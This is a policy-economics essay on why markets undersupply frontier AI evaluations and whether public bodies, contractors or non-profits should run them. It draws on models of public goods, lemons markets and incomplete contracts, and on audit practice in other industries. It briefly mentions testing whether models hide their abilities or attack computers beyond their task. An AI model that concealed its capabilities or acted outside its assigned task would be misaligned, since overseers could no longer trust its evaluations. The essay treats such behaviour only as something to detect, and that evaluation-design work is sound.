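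Buyers also cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Research may fail, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. For these reasons, Arrow thought a "downward bias" in the resources that go to invention was very likely.

Evaluation methods have most of these features. If one organisation finds a good way to measure how long a task a model can complete, others can adopt the idea without paying. The buyer's difficulty is worse for test sets than for inventions, because a developer that inspects the questions before buying could train on them and spoil the test for every later customer.

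Arrow's analysis implies that firms will readily sell custom evaluations billed by the hour but will spend too little on general methods. It also implies that profitable methods will tend to stay secret, so fewer people can use them or find their mistakes.

### When buyers cannot judge quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) examines markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In its used-car example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times its quality. If buyers also knew the quality, every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides.

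But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars with a quality of 1 or less. Their average quality is 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, who won't pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the best remaining cars then leave the market. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars sell.

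The same problem arises in two frontier AI markets. In the market for models, a business customer cannot easily tell a carefully tested model from a carelessly tested one, so a careful developer has trouble charging for its care. In the market for evaluations, thorough evaluators need more staff and time than superficial ones, yet their reports may look much the same. Unlike a used-car buyer, a developer that pays for an evaluation may want the superficial one, because it will probably find fewer faults.

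Akerlof described several private remedies. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by going elsewhere, and a licence certifies that its holder has some level of skill. People who can recognise quality can also profit by vouching for it, more or less as a respected evaluation firm does. But he noted that such institutions are not small competitors among many, and that power can concentrate in them. He also saw that when buyers judge a group by its average, the reward for good work goes mainly to the group. Each evaluator benefits from the trade's good reputation and can save money by contributing little to it.

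Guarantees and brand names work only if buyers eventually find out what they bought. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased.

Many safety evaluations are credence goods, meaning that customers cannot easily judge their quality even after buying them. For example, an evaluator may report that a model could not help a novice make a biological weapon. If no attack follows, the customer has learned almost nothing about the evaluator, because such attacks are rare even when the test is poor. By contrast, programmers who rely on a misleading score for how well a model writes software soon notice the problem.

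The market will therefore probably separate good evaluators from bad ones when they assess everyday performance, but largely fail to do so when they assess rare or hidden harms. More competition might not help, because developers would have more lenient evaluators to choose from.

### Bargaining, reputation and liability

Ronald Coase thought economists had been too quick to follow Pigou. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he considered a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. If bargaining costs nothing and the law makes clear who is liable, the two will agree on whatever arrangement produces the most value. A liable rancher pays for the damage, or keeps fewer cattle if that is cheaper. If he isn't liable, the farmer can pay him to keep fewer. The herd ends up the same size either way, and liability only determines who pays. Coase knew that real bargaining is seldom free,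 and he wanted economists to compare its costs with those of state action, which can also fail.

Coase's argument works well for the five developers and their first test set, because they are few, each knows roughly what it would gain, and they can sign a contract. The argument works badly between the developers and the public, because millions of people would have to agree on an offer and each would have a reason to let the others pay. Many of them don't know that a particular model endangers them, and some are not yet born. It is also often unclear whether a developer is entitled to release a risky model or the public is entitled to be free of the risk, so neither side knows what it would be trading.

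Coase also examined the lighthouse, the textbook example of a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Stuart Mill's 1848 argument that nobody would build lighthouses from self-interest, because nobody can make ships at sea pay a toll. In a 1974 paper, Coase described English lighthouses that private individuals had built and run, and whose agents collected tolls in port. The tolls depended on the state, because the Crown granted and enforced the right to them. This history suggests that a compulsory levy on developers could pay private organisations to write tests in the public interest.

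Reputation and liability can sometimes replace a bargain, because a developer that expects to lose customers or pay damages already counts part of the harm as its own cost. Reputation works only if people notice the harm and connect it with the right model, which is easy with offensive text but very hard with a gradual loss of skill among office workers. Liability requires a court to trace the harm to the developer, which is difficult if a criminal used textbooks and a search engine as well as the model.

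For liability to work, the developer must also be able to pay. A company can lose no more than it owns, so once the damage from a disaster would exceed its assets, a larger disaster would cost it nothing extra. Its incentive to prevent the worst outcomes is therefore too small, even if the courts work perfectly.

Leading developers test whether their models help with biological and chemical weapons, and publish some of the results, although on this reasoning they should test mainly for moderate, visible harms that people can trace. Fear of regulation and the convictions of their staff may explain part of this. Philanthropy also pays for some of the independent evaluators, which is hard to explain by self-interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments on public goods also challenge the standard analysis to some extent. It is therefore safer to predict that private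 actors will supply too little evaluation than that they will supply none.

### Disclosure without a rule

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why sellers might reveal their products' quality even when no law requires it. Suppose that products have grades from 1 to 10, equally common, and that a seller can prove its grade but cannot fake one. If every seller stays silent, buyers assume the average grade, 5.5. That estimate is too low for a product graded 10, so its seller publishes the grade. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 9, so they lower their estimate to 5, and the seller of a 9 publishes too. This continues until only sellers of a 1 remain, and they gain nothing by publishing. Buyers end up knowing every grade because they take silence as a sign of low quality.

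The result fits capability scores fairly well. Customers care about these scores and assume every developer has them, and nearly all the companies in the transparency index publish some. Most of the same companies say little about their training data, and customers do not seem to have punished them for it.

The theory holds only if buyers know that the seller has the information. When a developer may never have run a test, buyers cannot tell whether its silence means it got a bad result or has no result. A developer that fears a bad result can then protect itself by not testing, so it has an incentive to avoid testing where it would otherwise have had an incentive to disclose.

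Sellers must also be able to prove what they claim. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weak evidence that a model lacks them unless the developer also shows how hard it tried to draw them out. Disclosure must also have few drawbacks, but test questions soon become useless once published, and a full account of how a model helped with a weapon might help someone else build one.

Most importantly, disclosure works only if the people who read it can reward or punish the seller. A software firm choosing a coding assistant may not care how the model scores in virology, and most of the people whom that ability might harm are not customers. A legal duty could supply some of the missing conditions. If developers had to list the tests they did not run as well as those they did, readers would know why a result was missing.

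### Are test sets public goods?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, apply the theory of public goods directly to benchmarks. Their model starts from the score that an AI system receives:

score = true quality + systematic bias + noise ÷ B

B is the benchmark's validity, and scores become noisier as it falls. Validity is the weighted sum of each question's contribution. A question contributes most when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models, because the leading models all get much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong. It contributes less as it becomes familiar, and nothing once models or their developers can fully predict it. Better models therefore lower a benchmark's validity even if nobody cheats, and benchmark writers have to replace its questions with harder ones, which fewer experts can produce.

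The last step compares what society should spend with what a private producer will spend. Let V be the value of validity to society, I the investment in it and C the cost of that investment. Society should invest until

V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

which means until a little more investment adds as much value as it costs. The producer receives only a fraction α of the value, so it stops earlier, at the point where

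α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

The shortage depends on α. In the invented example, a developer that built the first test set alone would get 3 of the 15, so α would be 0.2. For the club of five, α is 1 and the shortage disappears. For the water-supply test, the club gets 4 of the 44, so α is about 0.09. Esposito and Zhang assume that α is below 1, and they leave its actual value, and whether it differs between fields, to later research. Their proof of underinvestment is sound, but it relies on an assumption that may hold for some tests and not others.

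The paper's data cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who do AI training and evaluation work through micro1, which recruits and deploys them. On average they earned about 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and those with the most difficult tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35 to 50% more. This supports the claim that hard questions are expensive to write, but it isn't evidence of a market failure. Good surgeons are scarce and expensive too, and the high pay shows that somebody is already buying this work.

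Whoever holds a secret test set decides which models take the test and who sees the results, so the holder can exclude others and sell access. A published test set excludes nobody, but one developer can damage it for everyone by training on the questions, because that developer's score is then no longer comparable with the others. These problems cast doubt on both parts of Esposito and Zhang's claim that a well-designed benchmark that serves as a public standard is non-excludable and non-rival.

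According to the book chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, excluding anyone from a pure public good is inefficient once the good exists. But excluding people is often the only way to keep a test set useful, and even secrecy may only slow its decline. When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's own service, the questions pass through the developer's computers, so the evaluator needs a contract or a technical barrier to stop the developer from keeping them.

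The case for public money still holds, but it is narrower. In a 1955 passage reproduced in KEI's *Social Goods*, Samuelson called the public good an extreme case and thought that many government activities blended it with the ordinary private good. In evaluation, the method for writing a good test is close to a public good, as is a reliable finding once it is published, but the test questions in current use are not. Esposito and Zhang's recommendation fits this division, since they would protect the questions and publish how the institution writes them, checks for leaks and retires those that have become too easy.

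Another argument does not depend on evaluation being a public good. A developer gains if a benchmark covers what its models do well and omits what they do badly, and it gains more as regulators and customers give the score more weight. The developer therefore has a reason to influence the choice of questions, so a market could produce many benchmarks but few that a regulator should trust.

### Is AI safety itself a public good?

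*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies a broader version of the argument to AI safety as a whole, comparing it to a stable climate. Companies bear the costs of safety measures, while the benefits reach people everywhere, including in countries that contributed nothing. Each company and country therefore has a reason to wait for others to act.

Safety work needs computing power, money and specialists, and whatever one project uses is unavailable to others. Governments may keep safety tools to themselves to gain an advantage over rivals, and some safety research also makes models more capable, which is a reason not to share it. A lower risk of disaster can therefore be a public good even though producing it requires private and club goods. Calling safety a public good gives little help in deciding which of these inputs a government should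 buy.

Blomquist and colleagues also worry that treating safety as everyone's responsibility could take pressure off the few developers and states with the most control over the risk. This is a serious objection to using the idea to guide funding, because a company that releases a dangerous product exposes others to harm, and it would be odd to describe that as merely failing to donate.

The benefit of evaluation depends on how separate contributions combine. Sometimes one success serves everyone. For example, if one group found a better way to detect that a model is hiding its abilities, every evaluator could use it. A single state might pay for such work if it had enough at stake, and the economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for actors in that position. In other cases, the result depends on the weakest participant. If unsafe development anywhere can endanger people everywhere,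 excellent evaluations of ten careful developers do not make up for an eleventh that tests nothing. More research money will not solve that problem, because somebody has to be able to make the eleventh developer take part.

### What to expect for each function

These theories predict that private actors will supply less evaluation than is efficient, but the shortfall could be slight or nearly total. They do not show that a government would do better. They could also be wrong. For example, Pigou's account would be doubtful if developers with little reputation to lose and no fear of lawsuits tested as thoroughly as leading developers.

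The prediction that private actors will supply too little evaluation is strongest for tracking effects on society, because hardly anyone can collect payment for the benefit. It is most mixed for building tests, since a firm or a club can profit from many of them.

| Function | What private actors should supply | What they should neglect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Deciding what risk is acceptable and acting on results | Limits that protect the developer's own business | Limits that outsiders would accept, because the developer bears the whole cost of delay and only part of the harm |
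| 2. Building test methods and test sets | Tests of skills that customers pay for | Tests of harm to outsiders, general methods that rivals can copy, and replacements for worn-out public test sets |
| 3. Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Tests by developers with a valuable reputation or large assets at risk | Tests by the least careful developers, and tests for disasters too large for any company to pay for |
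| 4. Testing behaviour and safeguards with access to internals | Checks for faults that customers would notice, such as an agent that deletes their files | Checks for rare or hidden behaviour, and access for outsiders whose findings the developer has reason to fear |
| 5. Auditing governance and security | Audits that large customers or investors demand | Strict audits, because readers cannot easily tell them from lenient ones and the developer chooses the auditor |
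| 6. Tracking effects on society | Studies of effects that threaten sales or reputation | Most other studies, especially of slow changes with many causes |
| 7. Collecting and investigating incidents | Private exchanges among developers about faults that threaten them all | Public reports of incidents that outsiders would not otherwise discover |
| 8. Checking the evaluators | Voluntary standards that improve the good name of the trade | Enforcement that would cost a member its clients |

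## If the public pays, should a public body do the work itself?

A government that agrees to pay for the water-supply test still has to decide who will write it. It could hire its own scientists, or it could pay outsiders, as governments do for most road building, through a contract with a testing firm or a grant to a university or non-profit. Market-failure theory doesn't help with this choice, since it explains only why private money is missing.

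*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should provide a service through its own employees. The paper starts from the point that the choice would not matter if a contract could specify everything, because the government could get the same result from a company as from its staff. But real contracts are incomplete, and whoever controls the facility, whether the company or the government, decides what to do in situations the contract doesn't cover. Competition is a separate matter, because public teams can compete with one another and a private contractor can have a monopoly.

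### What a contract leaves out

In the model, a manager provides a basic service at an agreed price and can put extra effort into changing it. An amount of effort e finds savings worth c(e), but these lower the quality of the service by b(e). An amount i raises quality by β(i), after subtracting any extra cost. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1. The manager and the government can both see what happens to quality, but neither could prove it in court, so they cannot make the contract depend on it. The total gain over the basic service is

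c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

This total is largest when the benefit of a little more effort of either kind equals its cost. Neither a contractor nor a public employee chooses those levels of effort, as these conditions show (a prime mark means the effect of a little more effort).

| | Effort to cut costs | Effort to improve quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
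| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | ½ λ (c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | ½ λ β′(i) = 1 |

The contractor can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps all the savings, while the government bears the loss of quality. The contractor's first condition therefore omits b′, and the contractor cuts costs too far. To profit from improving the service, the contractor has to negotiate a new price, and under the model's assumptions the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore puts too little effort into improvement.

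A public employee needs permission for either change, so the negotiation covers the harm as well as the saving. But the employee gets at most half of the gain, and often less, because the government can give the job to someone else and still use part of the idea. The symbol λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gain that the government cannot get without this employee. The employee has as much reason as a contractor to improve the service when λ = 1, and less reason when λ is lower.

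The contractor is therefore always cheaper, but quality could be better or worse. Contracting out is clearly right when savings do little damage to quality, as in Hart and colleagues' example of garbage collection. It also suits weapons procurement, because the government can specify how a weapon must perform and needs new designs. Public provision is clearly right when the damage to quality nearly cancels the savings, and either improvements matter little or public employees have good incentives to make them.

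They thought prisons were close to this last case, even though prison contracts can be very detailed. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, but most of them required a written policy on some subject without specifying what it should contain. A contract in Tennessee relied heavily on these standards and placed three government employees permanently on site, but it specified little about the quality of the guards. When the state compared prisons, a private one reported 214 injuries over 15 months, while two public ones reported 21 and 51, although differences in reporting may explain some of the gap.

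ESMOR's contract at an immigration detention centre in New Jersey allowed it to hire people who had guarded goods in warehouses, but the company broke the terms on training. When a riot started in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. A few cases like these prove little about private prisons in general, and Hart and colleagues say no systematic evidence existed. But the cases show how a contractor can satisfy a long list of standards and still provide a poor service. An evaluation standard that asks for a written test procedure and a log of hours would have the same weakness.

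### A benchmark run and an open-ended search

A routine benchmark run is easy to specify in a contract, which can set the questions, the settings, the number of attempts and the scoring program. The government can also have a second laboratory repeat a sample. A contractor that saves money by automating the work does little harm.

An open-ended search for dangerous behaviour, such as testing whether a model hides its abilities or attacks computers outside its assigned task, is harder to specify in a contract. The contract can require ten people for four weeks and a file of transcripts, but a contractor could meet those terms by having junior staff repeat well-known attacks, and the government might not notice. Improvements are also worth far more in this kind of work, because the most useful attacks are often ones nobody had thought of when the contract was signed.

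Some invented numbers show how these features pull against each other. Let savings be c(e) = 8√e for both tasks. For the benchmark run, suppose that savings do no harm and that improvements bring in β(i) = 2√i. For the search, suppose that each saving destroys quality worth three-quarters of the money saved, but that improvements bring in 12√i. The conditions above then give these total gains:

| | Best possible | Private contractor | Public employee, λ = 1 | Public employee, λ = ½ |
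| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark run | 17 | 16.75 | 12.75 | 7.4 |
| Open-ended search | 37 | 19 | 27.75 | 16.2 |

The contractor does the benchmark run almost perfectly. In the search, the contractor's cost-cutting loses 8 and its improvements gain 27, for a net gain of 19. A public employee whom the government cannot replace does much better, but one who is half replaceable does slightly worse. The difficulty of writing a contract therefore doesn't by itself justify doing the search in-house. The public body must also give its staff a reason to look for new things.

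The model may make public bodies look better than they are on this point. In the model, an employee with rare skills can bargain for a share of an idea's value, but civil-service pay scales seldom allow that. On the other hand, the model leaves out that people often search for dangerous behaviour because they find the work interesting or important.

A government can also make a search easier to judge by giving the same model to two teams and comparing what they find, or by planting a known fault and seeing who notices it. Either method would make a careless contractor easier to catch, which would strengthen the case for contracting out. But the government would still need officials competent to run these checks and enforce the contract. Hart and colleagues note that the immigration service didn't do all it could to enforce its contract with ESMOR.

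Their basic model also assumes that officials want what is best for the public. When they drop that assumption, a corrupt politician contracts out too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a secure contract than a manager will pay for an insecure job. A politician who wants the support of public-sector unions keeps too much work in-house.

### Loyalty and trust

Hart and colleagues thought a government should conduct its own foreign policy because no contract could anticipate the decisions involved. A private State Department could demand more money every time the government changed its mind about a country. Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied why organisations do some work themselves and buy the rest, gave another reason in a 1999 article on public and private bureaucracies. He classed foreign affairs as a sovereign transaction, which requires probity, meaning loyalty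 and honesty in carrying out the state's business.

Williamson accepted that public agencies are slow and that their employees gain little from working harder. For sovereign transactions, he considered this partly a strength, because someone with a secure job, fixed pay and strict procedures has little to gain from slanting a report to please a customer. He did not extend the argument to ordinary purchases, and he regarded the public agency as a last resort, to be used only when markets, contracts, firms and regulation were all worse options.

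Only a few parts of evaluation look like sovereign transactions. Telling ministers that a foreign company's model could help design a nuclear weapon probably is one, and so is deciding to block a release. Running 600 questions through a model is a service the government can buy. Williamson's test depends on probity, which is hard to measure, so an agency can claim that almost any task requires it. Loyalty to the government of the day can also discourage honesty if a result would embarrass that government.

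A non-profit offers a different kind of protection. It may not distribute its surplus to the people who control it, so they have less to gain from cheating. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this rule the nondistribution constraint and used it to explain why non-profits tend to appear where buyers cannot judge what they are paying for. A person who gives money for famine relief abroad, for example, cannot see whether the food arrives. If a company provided the relief, its owners could deliver less and keep the difference.

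A government that pays for an open-ended search is in much the same position as the donor. In the earlier model, the nondistribution constraint reduces the temptation to save money at the expense of quality, but managers can still spend a surplus on comfortable offices or work less hard. Non-profits also have no shareholders to supply capital, so they may grow slowly when demand for testing jumps. They can also be biased for reasons other than profit. A non-profit may depend on a single donor or on a developer's goodwill, and its founders may hold strong views about how dangerous AI is.

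Hansmann's argument gives a reason to fund a non-profit with a grant rather than contract with a firm, at least where quality is hard to see. It gives no reason to prefer a public agency to either, unless the task also needs legal powers or access to state secrets.

### What other risky industries do

Governments have faced this choice before. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues for a 2024 conference on AI and ethics, compares how nine industries arrange their audits. The cases, mostly American, are aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts, securities, radio devices, three kinds of cybersecurity, and the EU's regime for large online platforms. An August 2025 revision, retitled *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, makes the same recommendations.

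The comparison uses seven factors that affect what kind of auditor an industry needs. The table shows how the researchers measured each one and what they found for cybersecurity at American nuclear power plants.

| Factor | Measure | Nuclear cybersecurity | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of international standards, and share still in draft | More than 2,000 pages, less than half in draft | Medium |
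| Harm to outsiders | Impact and likelihood in a national risk register | "Catastrophic" | High |
| Public attention | Google News results over five years | 43 million | High |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | 1,500 | High |
| Cost of checking claims | How invasive the audit is | Inspections and simulations | Medium |
| Sensitivity of information | Government secrecy rules | Restricted | High |
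| Rarity of skills | Typical specialist's salary | $122,000 | Medium |

(The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms would score 1,000 and a monopoly 10,000.)

Stein and colleagues distinguish four types of auditor. A public body is independent and can demand access, but it adds staff slowly. A private auditor appointed by a public body brings specialist skills, but tendering takes time and some work requires security clearance. A private auditor chosen by the company can expand quickly but has a reason to be lenient. The company's own auditors know the product best but are the least independent. These descriptions are idealised, and the researchers acknowledge that many publicly appointed auditors also do consulting work that creates conflicts of interest.

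To choose among the four types of auditor, a government first asks how critical the audit is, which depends mainly on the size and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information. It then asks who has the necessary people, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently, given how many audits there will be. Finally, it picks the type that fits both answers.

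Independence is essential in nuclear cybersecurity because a catastrophe is possible and information is restricted. The market is concentrated, so even a slow-growing public body can handle the few companies in it, and strong public attention makes it easier for that body to build capacity. The actual arrangement fits this reasoning. Everyone helps develop the audit methods, and both public bodies and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, but only public bodies judge it. Public bodies also check the auditors.

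Radio devices, at the other end of the scale, can do relatively little harm, and there are too many for a public body to test every one. Private parties therefore carry out most of the work.

### The allocation for AI

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, run tests that concern critical risks such as threats to national security, require grey-box or white-box access, and involve sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance audits, most security audits and some black-box tests, such as benchmark runs. Supervision would include accrediting the auditors and penalising poor work.

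This agrees with Hart and colleagues about benchmark runs, but the two approaches differ on security audits, which Stein and colleagues consider fairly standardised. Checking that a company has a security policy is standardised, but it is much closer to an open-ended search to try to steal the company's model weights the way a foreign intelligence service would. A contractor could test everything on its list and still miss the route a real attacker would take. Stein and colleagues make an exception for some security audits with sensitive information, and that exception probably covers simulated attacks of this kind.

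They also suggest that a public testing team might include senior staff from the developer. That would help the team understand an unfamiliar model, but it would give up some of the independence that justified using a public body. The developer's staff could instead answer questions and fix technical problems without having a say in the conclusions.

Who should do the work may change over time. In aviation, nuclear security and the life sciences, public bodies used what they learned from years of access to companies to write more standardised guidelines, which later allowed private auditors to do some of the work. In the earlier model's terms, experience made it possible to write better contracts. A public body might therefore start by running a new type of test itself and contract it out after a few years.

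The evidence for this allocation is limited. Stein and colleagues studied only nine cases and found that more critical industries tend to have more public involvement, but they compared ranks, which don't measure how far apart the industries are. They also did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. They assume, following the economist Claude Ménard's work on hybrid organisations, that a regime works well when the auditor suits the conditions. The cases therefore show what governments chose to do, and some of those choices may have been mistakes or political accidents.

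Some of the measurements are also very rough. The news searches returned 43 million results for cybersecurity at nuclear plants but about 50,000 for cybersecurity in power grids, and the gap is probably due more to the search terms than to public concern. For AI, the researchers had no reliable data on market shares, so they assumed two firms with 25% each and four with 12.5% each, which gives a Herfindahl index of 1,875.

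AI's position is uncertain. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, nuclear plants average about 2.6, while Stein and colleagues put advanced AI anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. That range runs from below cybersecurity in power grids, where private auditors do much of the work, to above nuclear plants. The recommendation for direct public testing depends on accepting that the risk is high, which the comparison with other industries cannot establish.

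### How many people would it take?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of employees for auditing. They counted the relevant staff at regulators in the other industries, divided by each industry's revenue, and multiplied by the American generative AI industry's 2024 revenue, which they put at $25 billion. Aviation has about 1,800 such staff, which scales to between 600 and 900 for AI. Medical devices have about 1,200, which scales to only 100 to 200 because that industry's revenue is much larger.

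Nuclear cybersecurity gives the highest figure, between 1,250 and 2,000 people. That figure is based on only about 40 employees and a market the researchers estimated at well under a billion dollars, so a small error in either number would change it by hundreds.

The AI industry's revenue has since grown far beyond $25 billion. At $100 billion, the same method would give 2,400 to 3,600 people using the aviation ratio and 400 to 800 using the medical one. But a developer that sells four times as much of the same model doesn't need four times as many tests. Stein and colleagues concede that revenue is an imperfect guide, and its rapid growth has made it less reliable.

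A better guide is the number of models and the work each requires. Eleven practitioners from developers, regulators, universities and non-profits gave the researchers estimates for auditing a single model within one to three years, if the risk proved high. Documenting a company's quality management would take one to three people two to eight weeks. Having subject experts attack the model would take 10 to 100 people for a month, and testing for hidden abilities and tendencies would take about the same amount of work.

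Those two kinds of test alone take between 20 and 200 months of work per model. Testing ten models a year would need roughly 17 to 170 full-time staff, not counting the work of writing new tests or checking private auditors. Hundreds of staff is therefore a reasonable estimate, although the number could rise as developers release more models or fall as evaluators automate more of their work. Most would need technical skills. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices directly, technical specialists make up more than 70% of the auditing teams. A body that only supervised private auditors could employ more generalists.

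### Who should write the tests?

Developing a test and running it are different jobs, but they are hard to separate completely. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* points out that interpreting a result may require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. Some methods also have to be adapted to each model, so the people who develop them need as much access to the model as those who run them.

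The paper describes four ways to develop a test. A public institute can do it alone, which protects secrets and maintains independence from developers, but costs a lot and doesn't help outside evaluators grow. It can work jointly with contractors, which adds specialist knowledge but requires more coordination. It can give grants to independent groups, who are freer to experiment and to repeat one another's work but harder to supervise. Developers can also write the tests themselves. They have the expertise and can do it cheaply, but they have an interest in the result.

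The paper proposes nine criteria for choosing between these routes. Four concern the risk being tested, and the other five concern the method. A government would first use them to identify who can develop a given test, then to decide which of those candidates should do it.

Secrecy prevents most candidates from writing some nuclear tests, but the paper warns against exaggerating how often this applies. Many biology tests measure how well a model explains laboratory methods or troubleshoots experiments, and writing them requires no security clearance. If serious harm could occur soon and no test exists, whoever can write one fastest should do so, even if a slower group would be more independent.

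The required level of access depends on how the developer will release the model. If anyone will be able to download the weights and train the model further, evaluators need to be able to do the same, because criminals will. The paper suggests sometimes testing closed models this way too, since thieves might steal their weights. The other criteria include how rare the necessary skills are, how much development costs, and how closely the developer's incentives match the public's interest in preventing the harm.

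Two American projects from 2026 divide the work in different ways. In July, NIST opened a programme in which it holds the test data itself. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a closed test environment where models face questions their developers have not seen. NIST uses the same data and scoring for every model, so participants can compare their models directly without anyone training on the questions.

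Participation in NIST's AI model evaluation programme is voluntary. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet test for dangerous capabilities. NIST plans to add language processing and other subjects later, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported.

Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, developed the chemistry benchmark DualChem jointly with CAISSI under a research agreement, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The benchmark appeared in October, and Scale's head of policy said that the government chose the subject. The 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

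Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they had classified a question as potentially dangerous. These are the company's own results, and outsiders cannot easily check them because the questions are secret.

Under this type of agreement, an American agency may contribute staff and facilities but may not pay its partner. Scale therefore needed another reason to take part, plausibly a good reputation with a large potential customer. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could easily repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about. That would give CAISI many tests quickly, but the agency would depend on one supplier to replace any test that stopped being useful. Scale also has ties to the industry, since Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025.

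If we apply the idea of control in Hart and colleagues' model to evaluation, the facility that matters most is the secret test set and the computers that run it. A government can hire a firm to write the questions and still control both, as long as the contract requires the firm to hand over the questions and the notes on how they were written. NIST's programme shows that a public body can hold test data and run a common service. Such a body can still buy the test content elsewhere.

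### The eight functions

The theories agree most about work that is either easy to specify or inseparable from state power. They disagree most about testing with access to a model's internals, because that work is hard to specify, is sometimes secret and depends heavily on new ideas.

| Function | Where the theories agree | Where they part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Deciding what risk is acceptable and acting on results | A public body should take binding decisions, because no contract can anticipate them and they use state power | The framework of Stein and colleagues covers audits and leaves out enforcement, so it adds little here |
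| 2. Building test methods and test sets | Outsiders can write most tests, while those based on state secrets need a public body or cleared contractors | Hart and colleagues would favour firms if the government can check the questions; Hansmann would favour non-profits if it cannot |
| 3. Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Public staff should run or closely direct tests that use classified knowledge | Contractors suit routine runs, but the case is less clear when a low score may just reflect a weak attempt |
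| 4. Testing behaviour and safeguards with access to internals | The buyer cannot easily judge how thorough the work was | Stein and colleagues favour public bodies or their appointees for critical risks; Hansmann's reasoning favours non-profits; for Hart and colleagues it depends on how well public staff are motivated |
| 5. Auditing governance and security | Private auditors can check documents and procedures against a clear standard | Stein and colleagues would leave most security audits to private firms; the other theories give reasons for public control of realistic attacks and of work involving state secrets |
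| 6. Tracking effects on society | Outside researchers can do much of the work with public money, since little of it is secret | Long studies are hard to specify in advance, which favours stable institutions, but these could be public or non-profit |
| 7. Collecting and investigating incidents | A non-profit can keep a public catalogue, while compulsory investigations need state authority | Hart and colleagues' reasoning warns against contracting out an investigation whose thoroughness nobody can check; Williamson's applies mainly where national security is at stake |
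| 8. Checking the evaluators | A public body should have the final say, as it does in nuclear cybersecurity | Private bodies could write standards and carry out routine checks, if officials know enough to supervise them |

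## Who should track effects on society and investigate incidents?

Tracking AI's effects on society and investigating incidents both involve studying events that nobody planned as a test. Developers, government offices and the people harmed each hold some of the evidence, so a public body has to establish who can obtain it before deciding who should analyse it.

### What a test before release cannot show

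Tests before release score a model's output but can't measure how much the model will change people's lives. The size of this effect on society depends on how many people use the model, how long they use it and what they would have done otherwise, and no one can observe any of this before launch.

Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that harms such as dependence on a model build up over months of use, so a fixed set of test prompts cannot reveal them. A lonely user may get a kind, accurate reply every evening for a year and gradually stop seeing friends, although a reviewer would pass every reply. Effects on work and public debate also reach people who never use the model, such as a graduate whom a firm decides not to hire.

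Rare harms are hard to see for a different reason. Suppose that a harm strikes 1 user in 100,000. The chance that a study of n users contains no case at all is

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

If a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users, a study needs about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. (Dividing 3 by the rate gives the approximate number of users needed.) A trial with 1,000 participants would have a 1% chance of seeing a case. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and the same harm would affect 12,000 of them.

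One case wouldn't show that the model caused the harm, either. Suppose that 10 people in 100,000 suffer the harm without using the model, and that using it raises the figure to 11. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 16 million users and 16 million comparable non-users. No evaluator can recruit that many. A developer's logs cover enough people but don't show who later fell ill. That information is in hospital records, which don't show who used a chatbot.

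### Who holds the evidence

Developers know what people do with their models. Statistical offices can survey a representative sample of a country's firms or households. Researchers can run experiments, the most reliable way to establish causes, but often have no access to data on real usage.

OpenAI's usage study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025) sampled more than a million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software sorted the messages by topic and purpose so that no researcher had to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, but users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and 1.9% of that is roughly 340 million, so emotional reliance may not be a minor matter.

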